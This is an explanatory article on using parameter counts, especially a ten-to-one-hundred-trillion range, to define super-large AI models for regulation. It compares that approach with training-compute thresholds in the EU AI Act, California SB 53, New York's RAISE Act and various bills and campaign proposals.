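# Defining super-large AI models by parameter count: the ten-to-one-hundred-trillion range and its alternatives

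## What parameters are, and which models reach ten trillion

Artificial intelligence (AI) models range from those that run on a phone to those that need racks of specialised computers. Some people who want to regulate AI would apply strict rules only to the largest models, so they need a way to identify them. One way is a parameter threshold, which applies the rules to any model with more than a stated number of parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A threshold between ten trillion and one hundred trillion parameters would cover only super-large models. No known law or treaty uses that range, although parameter counts appear in a few legal definitions. The main AI laws in force use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into making a model. Other approaches use what a model can do in tests, or the size of the company that built it.

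### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers through dozens of layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, also called weights.

Parameters start with random values. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage of existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token. The algorithm then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions or work through problems, and usually change the parameters' values but not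 their number.

A model's parameter count is therefore part of its design, which the developer fixes before training begins. Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* calls it a rough measure of scale, though not necessarily of capability. How well size predicts capability is disputed.

The amount of training is a different quantity, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records on more than 3,700 machine learning models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. When a developer has not reported its training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of data. A short formula does most of that work:

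C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses to process one token), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is the sum of the FLOP from two stages. In the forward stage, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. The backward stage, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four FLOP. The result is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

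*10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese commentary published by TMTPost in August 2026, works through the example of a model with ten trillion parameters, about one trillion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the 10¹² active parameters and the 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over four times the commentary's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

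### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so its active and total parameter counts are the same. Most of the largest models whose designs are public are instead mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. These split much of each layer into separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token, but they stay in memory and the router may well choose them for the next one. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because training determines what each block handles, and the result seldom matches a subject a person would recognise.

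Total and active parameter counts can differ widely, as they do in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. The company's technical description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, just under 4% of the total. The model's router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two further experts process every token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 27 times as much arithmetic per token. The previous generation, Kimi K2, had 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

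Models can thus differ in total parameters but take the same compute to train. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a dense model with 998 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters but 8.5 billion in total. Both trained on 20 billion tokens, which by the formula took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, although the second model is more than eight times the size of the first. A series of smaller models in the paper all had 82 million active parameters, but their totals ranged from 82 million to 765 million, depending only on the number of experts.

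A ten-trillion-parameter threshold must therefore specify whether it applies to total or active parameters. Kimi K3 would need about three and a half times as many total parameters to reach ten trillion, and almost a hundred times as many active parameters. When press reports and company announcements give only one number, it is nearly always the total.

### How much space the numbers take

A model's storage size depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one uses. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, ten trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes and one hundred trillion take up 200. Developers can save space by storing each parameter less precisely, which does not change the parameter count. At four bits each, ten trillion parameters would take up five terabytes. Kimi K3 uses four bits per weight, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes instead of the 5.6 they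 would need at 16 bits.

Ordinary disks hold that much cheaply, but a working model needs fast memory, which is expensive. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) illustrates this with Kimi K3. Cerebras makes computer chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory. Chieng rounds the model up to three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes at four bits each, or roughly 16 gigabytes for each of the model's 93 layers. The weights alone would fit on 35 wafers, but some layers also need room for a running record of each user's text, which brings the total to 59. By the same arithmetic, a ten-trillion-parameter model would need at least 114 wafers for its weights alone. Cerebras sells this hardware, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

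### The largest models of 2026

Public parameter counts for the largest models vary considerably in reliability. Some developers publish their counts, and a few, including Moonshot AI, also release the weights, which lets outsiders check the count. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max come from a company statement, which Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max*, along with a plan to release the weights. An executive's remark is weaker evidence. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports that Elon Musk gave the size of Grok 4.7, a model from his company xAI, on social media shortly before its planned launch. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose counts for their leading systems, so the numbers in circulation are outsiders' guesses.

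| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | The developer: Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Company statement: Avcıoğlu |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 2.1 trillion | Not stated | Musk's remark: The Standard |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | About 5 trillion | Unknown | Industry estimates: Reuters |
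| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | About 8 trillion | Unknown | Industry estimates: Reuters |
| Unreleased ByteDance model | Up to 10 trillion | Unknown | Unnamed insiders: Reuters |

Even these figures vary by source. The TMTPost commentary puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, while Alibaba's own statement gives 2.4 trillion. Alibaba is the better authority on its own model. The same passage wrongly credits Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its other model sizes also deserve some caution.

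Models above one trillion parameters are no longer rare. Alibaba was among the first Chinese companies to pass that mark, in September 2025, and DeepSeek followed in late April 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). By July, another Chinese developer, MiniMax, was preparing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters (The Decoder, *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model*). MiniMax's largest model at that point had 428 billion.

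As of early December 2026, no developer had published a count of ten trillion parameters or more for a model on general release. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to be the closest among companies whose plans have leaked, though the leaks conflict. In August, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report, which it could not verify, that a ByteDance model of up to ten trillion parameters was already in pre-training, the long first stage of training. The same month, LatePost's *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置* reported that ByteDance was still discussing a model of more than five trillion parameters, at an early stage and with no certainty of a release. One person close to the team compared the plan to a gamble. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) also used the lower figure. The accounts may describe two projects,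 or the same project at different times.

TMTPost's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, dated 19 November, still places the model of up to ten trillion parameters in pre-training. That stage usually takes three to six months, according to the Financial Times, so a run under way in early August could last until about February 2027.

Musk has also spoken of a ten-trillion-parameter training run at xAI, but no Grok model of that size has been released. On 10 November he said that the next version, Grok 4.8, had finished pre-training but needed more work, and that he expected its successor, Grok 5, to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported these remarks but gives no parameter count for either Grok model. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6, that model was also rumoured to have ten trillion parameters,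 which has not been confirmed.

A secret model could already have more than ten trillion parameters, and outside estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Epoch AI gives an error range for each of its estimates, for parameters as well as for compute. Its "confident" label means that the true value is probably within a factor of three of the estimate, its "likely" label within a factor of ten, and its "speculative" label within a factor of 31. Even the narrowest of these ranges, applied to the guess of eight trillion for Mythos 5, would run from 2.7 trillion to 24 trillion. Before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. The true figure was 104 billion, so the estimate was too low by about half, although the model's total parameter count and number of experts were already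 public.

### One hundred trillion and the brain

The top of the range is appealing because of a comparison with the human brain. Brain cells pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses, and learning changes how strongly a synapse transmits, much as training changes the values of a model's parameters. In People's Daily's *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026), a Moonshot AI representative compared parameters to the brain's neural connections and said that more of them let a model hold more knowledge. The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese researchers had earlier defined "brain-scale" AI as models with more than one hundred trillion parameters.

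That figure is uncertain. Common estimates of the number of synapses run from one hundred trillion to one thousand trillion. Researchers count synapses in tiny tissue samples and extrapolate, but the density differs between brain regions and changes with age. Using the top of the range instead of the bottom would put brain scale at one quadrillion parameters. The estimates therefore span a factor of ten, the same as the range from ten trillion to one hundred trillion parameters.

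Even accurate counts would not make the comparison sound, because a synapse and a parameter are different kinds of thing. A parameter is one number that normally stays fixed after training, whereas a synapse is a living structure that keeps changing while the brain works and whose behaviour depends on its chemistry and the timing of recent signals. Describing a synapse properly might take several numbers, and how many is an open question. A synapse also joins two particular cells, while a language model applies the same parameters to every token that reaches them. Much of the brain serves movement, balance and the running of the body, which have no counterpart in a language model. So nothing in neuroscience suggests that a model changes character at one hundred trillion parameters, although the number is an easy landmark to remember.

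### The giant models of 2021 and 2022

Chinese laboratories reached both ends of the range years ago, at least nominally. In 2021 researchers at Alibaba built M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with ten trillion parameters. According to *M6-10T* (2021), they pretrained it on 512 GPUs in ten days. Their method, "Pseudo-to-Real", began with a much smaller set of parameters that many layers shared. After some training, the researchers gave each layer its own copy and continued training so that the copies could diverge. This meant they didn't have to train all ten trillion parameters from the start. They judged the model mainly by log perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it beat their earlier model M6-T.

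This was real training, but it used little compute by present standards. If each GPU had sustained 100 trillion operations a second, a respectable rate for the time, ten days of training would have used about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. The hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model in the C = 6ND example would need about two thousand times as much. TMTPost calls M6 a ten-trillion model in parameters only, and judges that it would perform worse than today's small open models.

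The 174-trillion figure comes from BaGuaLu, a software system for training very large mixture-of-experts models on a new Chinese Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. Accounts differ on whether it trained a model of that size. *BAGUALU*, a 2022 conference paper by Ma, He, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the system can train models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over one exaflop (a billion billion operations per second), but claims only the "capability to train" for 174 trillion. The Decoder describes an initial test in which the team trained a model of 1.93 trillion parameters, and treats the 14.5-trillion and 174-trillion sizes as demonstrations of what the system could handle. But the Chinese abstract of *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, states that they trained a 174-trillion-parameter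 model, and Tom's Hardware reported the same in *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*.

The versions are compatible if "trained" means that the machine held a model of that size and carried out training steps on it. A complete training run is much harder to believe. At one exaflop per second, the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the earlier example would take the entire supercomputer nearly three years, and that example has only ten trillion parameters. BaGuaLu is good evidence that engineers in 2022 could fit 174 trillion parameters into a machine and update them, but it doesn't show what a fully trained model of that size could do.

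The Decoder expected at the time that BaGuaLu might soon train the first models beyond one hundred trillion parameters. Developers instead put their computing power into training smaller models for far longer. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's July launch post, presented the model as the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. That is less than a third of the size of M6-10T and about one sixtieth of the parameter count BaGuaLu is known for.

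## The case for counting parameters

M6-10T and BaGuaLu show that a model can have an enormous parameter count without being especially capable, so the case for a parameter threshold is mostly practical. A law needs a test that gives a company a definite answer about its own model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without knowing which products belong to it. If the definition is vague, cautious companies do more than the law requires and others break it by accident. The paper lists parameter count among the objective measures a regulator can check, but notes that many people consider training compute more reliable.

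### A sum anyone can do with the file

A finished model is a file of tables of numbers. Multiplying a table's rows by its columns gives its number of parameters, and adding these counts across all the tables gives the model's total.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a convenient example. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers and has 96 layers. In each layer, the part that compares tokens with one another has four square tables, each with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. The part that processes each token separately has two more tables, each four times as large as one of those squares. Each layer therefore holds as many parameters as 12 squares, and the whole model has about

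96 × 12 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

parameters. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers adds about 0.6 billion, which brings the total to roughly the 175 billion that OpenAI published.

Because these dimensions are part of the design, a developer can tell whether a parameter threshold applies before spending anything on training. Anyone who has the model file can repeat the calculation without the developer's help. A regulator without the file would have to rely on the developer's word.

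Training compute is harder to work out from a finished model than parameter count, because the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer used. It can also increase after the main training run. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in March 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold. A model could start below the threshold and cross it months later, while its parameter count stayed the same.

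Counting the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model is less simple. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report both the total number of parameters and the average number active across a wide range of inputs. The active number is also fixed in a model like Kimi K3, whose router always picks 16 experts. In other designs it can vary from token to token, so the average depends on the inputs used to measure it. The paper would also let the reported total differ from the true one by up to 10%, which seems generous for a number that developers can count exactly.

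### Memory and the cost of running a model

Parameter count also determines how much memory a model needs when people use it, and training compute does not. Suppose one developer trains a dense model of ten billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, and another trains a dense model of one trillion parameters on one trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, both use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a compute threshold would treat them alike. At four bits per parameter, the first model takes up five gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, while the second takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips.

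Almost no one could run a ten-trillion-parameter model themselves. Its weights take up five terabytes at four bits each, and the best graphics cards sold for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 157 of them just to hold the weights. Copying the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours. A parameter threshold at this level would therefore pick out models that only organisations with large data centres can run at a useful speed.

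Whether memory requirements are a good reason to regulate super-large models depends on the danger a government has in mind. If it worries about criminals running a dangerous model at home, it has more reason to regulate a small, capable model than a super-large one, and a ten-trillion-parameter threshold would exempt the small one. The memory argument works better for duties on the organisations that run the models, such as protecting the weights from theft or reporting where they are stored, because there would be few such organisations and data centres are hard to hide.

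### The number people already use

Developers who release their weights publish the parameter count partly because customers need it to choose hardware. Some put it in the model's name, as Meta did with Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The press uses the number because it is easy to compare with the previous model's. People's Daily, for example, put Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in its headline. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper published by the law firm Cravath, mentions the parameter count along with benchmark scores, revenue and user numbers as ways to tell models apart for regulation.

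The familiarity of parameter counts has some value in lawmaking. A legislator who has read about a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can see roughly where a ten-trillion line would fall, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations means little to most people. But the public can apply a parameter threshold only to models whose size it knows, and Anthropic and OpenAI keep the counts of their leading models secret.

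A parameter threshold could also back up a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that a second, partly redundant measure can be useful even if compute is the best single one. McKernon and colleagues likewise want a registry to track size, compute and training data, with a separate threshold for each. For example, a parameter threshold at ten trillion would catch TMTPost's hypothetical model, which has ten trillion parameters but takes only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, just below a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

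### Leaving nearly all developers alone

Much of the threshold's appeal comes from how high it is. Even the largest open models have well under ten trillion parameters, so universities, start-ups and companies that adapt other people's models could ignore the rule for years without hiring a lawyer to find out whether it applied to them.

Lower thresholds have met strong resistance. In 2024 critics attacked compute thresholds as arbitrary and as an attempt to regulate mathematics, according to SecurityWeek. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The same question applies to a threshold of ten trillion parameters, since a model's size has nothing to do with its purpose. A higher threshold only means that fewer developers reach it, and that they reach it later.

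In 2023, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* set out a Washington advocacy group's plan for a federal authority that would license frontier AI development. The group expected the plan to leave most AI developers unaffected. A model would count as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria, including a parameter count, apparently 80 billion. One reader objected that many academic models above 80 billion parameters performed far worse than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. Another argued that the plan would cover nearly every language model of the previous six months, because developers had trained them on so much data. The group then narrowed its claim, saying that the rules would currently affect only a few large laboratories and the people working with their models.

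A ten-trillion-parameter threshold avoids this dispute because it covers almost no existing models. Even Anthropic's Mythos 5 would be exempt if the industry estimate of eight trillion parameters is right. The threshold therefore suits people who think today's models need no special rules, but it offers little to anyone who thinks the leading models already do.

### Parameter counts in laws and bills

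Lawmakers have used parameter counts several times, but at much lower levels. Their usual purpose was to separate general-purpose models from small, specialised ones.

In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report on their work on "dual-use foundation models". To meet the definition, a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from the data itself without human labels), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples include helping non-experts to make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model still met the definition if its developer added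 safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities.

"Tens of billions" is an odd threshold because it lacks the precision that makes a parameter count attractive. A company with a 12-billion-parameter model could not be sure whether it met the condition. This mattered little in practice, since the reporting duty had its own numerical test. Until the Secretary of Commerce set detailed conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Under that interim test, a company could have trained TMTPost's ten-trillion-parameter model without reporting it.

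President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, includes some tasks similar to those in the revoked order and creates a category of "covered frontier models".

The European Union's AI Act mentions parameters in several places, including Recital 98, part of the explanatory text that introduces the law's binding articles. Under this recital, models with "at least a billion of parameters" that are trained on plenty of data, with self-supervision at scale, should count as showing "significant generality" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*). The threshold is meant to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, not to identify the largest models.

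The Act has a stricter category for those, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it does. The first criterion is "the number of parameters of the model", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The Annex gives no figure, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a very high count could support designation but would not settle it.

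A different annex may be more useful to someone who wants a parameter threshold. Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and provide it to authorities on request. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists "architecture and number of parameters" among the required contents. The law makes some exceptions for open-source models, but outsiders can usually count those models' parameters anyway. European regulators can therefore already request the parameter counts needed to apply a threshold, even from companies that don't publish them.

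American bills have mostly settled on one billion. In the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, a foundation model is one that, among other things, "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters". The word "generally" leaves some room for smaller models. The bill then applies only to those who provide a foundation model that meets at least one further test:

- It performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk, or could easily be modified to do so.
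- It has more than ten million monthly users.
- People download it more than ten million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Fully open-source models are exempt. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a sponsor, says the bill protects small deployers and researchers. The further tests provide that protection, because a threshold of one billion parameters is far too low to exempt these groups. Don Beyer, the lead sponsor, told Bloomberg Government that the aim was to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" law and the "Wild West" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).

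An earlier version of the bill, from December 2023, also used one billion parameters, according to BABL AI's *Proposed AI Transparency Act Introduced by U.S. Representatives*. The figure stayed the same while the largest open models grew past two trillion. The 2026 bill would let the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, update the figures for users, downloads and compute, but not the one for parameters. A fixed figure is reasonable for a minimum that only has to exclude very small models, but it would be a serious flaw in a threshold meant to track the largest ones.

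Massachusetts *Bill S.31*, from 2023, relied much more heavily on size. It defined a "large-scale" generative model as one with "a capacity of at least one billion parameters" that generates text or other output, and it included no test of compute or capability. OpenAI's GPT-2 had passed that threshold in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone, so the bill's "large-scale" category would now include some of the smallest language models in common use.

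### Thresholds from campaigners and researchers

Some campaigners chose low numbers because they wanted to stop most AI development. In April 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, announced a competition for students to draft an international treaty (*Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium*, 2023). The treaty was to ban training models "or combinations of models" with more than 500 million parameters. Including combinations would make it harder to avoid the ban by splitting one model into several. GPT-2, by then four years old, had three times as many parameters as the limit allowed.

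The 500-million figure began as an instruction to competition entrants, and no government backed it, though it sometimes circulates as part of a draft treaty. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* later announced the winners and made the entries freely available. In November 2023 a separate group of researchers published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and limited training compute instead of parameters.

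PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, proposed requiring an international agency's approval for training runs above "a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)". It also proposed a stricter rule that would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than one trillion parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

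Because any one of those conditions is enough, PauseAI's definition would class Alibaba's M6-10T as more powerful than GPT-4. M6-10T had ten times the permitted number of parameters in 2021, but TMTPost judges it worse than today's small open models. Models that people actually use soon passed the limit too. Alibaba released one with more than one trillion parameters less than a year after October 2024, the date of this version of PauseAI's proposal.

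These numbers differ so much because the people who proposed them wanted different things. A limit of 500 million parameters would stop nearly all work on language models, while a limit of ten trillion, 20,000 times higher, would affect almost none of it. Counting parameters makes either rule easy to state but doesn't help in choosing between them.

No known proposal puts the line between ten trillion and one hundred trillion parameters. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed in September 2024 comes closest. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if it met any of these conditions:

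- It uses at least one trillion active parameters.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its training data came to at least 100 trillion tokens.
- Its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and it specialises in a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or demonstrably makes work in one easier.

McKernon and colleagues offered the numbers as an example, setting them just above the models that existed at the start of 2024 so that the registry would cover the next generation without making developers register existing models. The largest model they found had 1.6 trillion total parameters, only a small fraction of them active. They expected regulators to keep revising the numbers because developers were learning to build more capable models with the same resources.

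For sparse models, a threshold of one trillion active parameters can correspond to a total within the ten-to-one-hundred-trillion range. Kimi K3 uses just under 4% of its parameters on each token, and a model with the same proportion would need about 27 trillion parameters in total to reach the threshold. TMTPost's example, which uses a tenth of its parameters, would reach it at exactly ten trillion. A dense model would reach it at one trillion, far below the range. McKernon and colleagues did not rely on size alone, however. A much smaller model would still have had to register if its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

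## The case for counting training compute

Alibaba's M6-10T has ten trillion parameters, but training it took too little compute to reach any of the main legal compute thresholds. Training compute measures the work that went into a model, which depends only partly on its size.

### One number for size and data

By the formula C = 6ND, training compute doubles if a developer doubles either the active parameters or the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute partly because it combines the two, so a single threshold can replace separate thresholds for size and data.

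The guidelines explain how the Commission decides whether a model counts as general-purpose under the AI Act. In practice, the Commission turned Recital 98's figure of a billion parameters into a compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP, roughly what developers use to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. By the formula, that would be about 17 trillion tokens.

To count as general-purpose, a model must not only meet the compute threshold but also generate language, or images or video from text, and be able to handle a wide range of tasks. The guidelines include the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, which is not general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says that its approach may change.

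### A first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives one of the most detailed arguments for compute thresholds. The paper is concerned with general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by automating hacking. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, which tends to bring more risk. These links are all loose, so the paper calls compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

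*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, illustrates how loose the link between compute and ability can be. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero in addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the scores jumped well above chance and kept rising with more compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. But people who rely on a model for arithmetic need the exact answer, so the jump matters in practice even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

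Training compute is a crude measure, but it can still be useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the planned amount of data. A large run costs so much that the company has to plan it carefully anyway. A law based on compute can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, while a rule based on test results would have to wait for a trained model. Parameter counts have the same advantage.

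Outsiders can also check compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at that speed, and more in practice, because training never keeps every chip fully busy. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model's design or data.

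The cost of compute protects smaller developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures assume a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and cover only the final large run, not staff, experiments or other expenses. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model. But this protection weakens over time, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.

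Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". The developer of a model that exceeds the threshold would have duties such as notifying the government and testing for dangerous abilities, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer might have to secure the weights as a precaution, but could relax the security if the tests showed little danger. The principle is that a crude measure should trigger fairly light duties, and heavier ones should require better evidence.

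Other laws already use size to decide who faces extra requirements. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The number of users doesn't show that a platform is harmful, but it helps regulators decide where to look. Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules to ignore compute, because problems such as discrimination in hiring or copyright infringement can arise with a model of any size.

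### How compute compares with parameters

Heim and Koessler accept that parameters are easy to count and that outsiders can verify the number. In a first-pass ranking of possible metrics, they rate parameters and compute equally highly on both points. But they rate parameters lower than compute for correlation with risk ("low to medium" against "medium") and for how hard the measure is to circumvent ("medium" against "high").

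Proponents of counting training compute mainly object that a model's parameter count can change without much change in what the model can do. A mixture-of-experts design can add many parameters, and pruning can remove many after training. But a developer that gets under a compute threshold by training for less time with the same methods ends up with a worse model.

They also consider the parameter count largely redundant. Training more parameters on the same data takes more compute, so a compute threshold already reflects model size. They expect developers to choose the most efficient balance between parameters and data, in which case one could estimate the parameter count of a given design from its total compute.

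This second argument is weaker. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is most efficient for training, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Compute also can't be used to work out who has enough memory to run a stolen model, whereas parameter count can. But compute is the better guide to roughly what the model can do.

With enough training data, a model of ten trillion parameters would usually pass a compute threshold too. A dense one would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after only 1.7 trillion tokens, while TMTPost's hypothetical model, with one trillion active parameters, would need about 17 trillion. Parameter and compute thresholds give more different results for models like Kimi K3, which has far fewer than ten trillion parameters but would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens. It would need 160 trillion to pass 10²⁶.

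### Compute thresholds in laws and bills

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model poses no such risk despite its compute. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the AI Act but left these rules on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

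*California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times the EU's, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations closes a small gap in the EU rule, which counts only floating-point operations, because developers could in principle do some of their training in integers. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

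The definition in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost above $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with California's definition, almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

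In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used the same threshold in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June. In July they introduced part of it as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold at 10²⁶.

A US Treasury rule applies to investors rather than developers. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, it restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI and other sensitive technologies. It requires notification for some investments when the AI system took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and prohibits some when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

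| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework |
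| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
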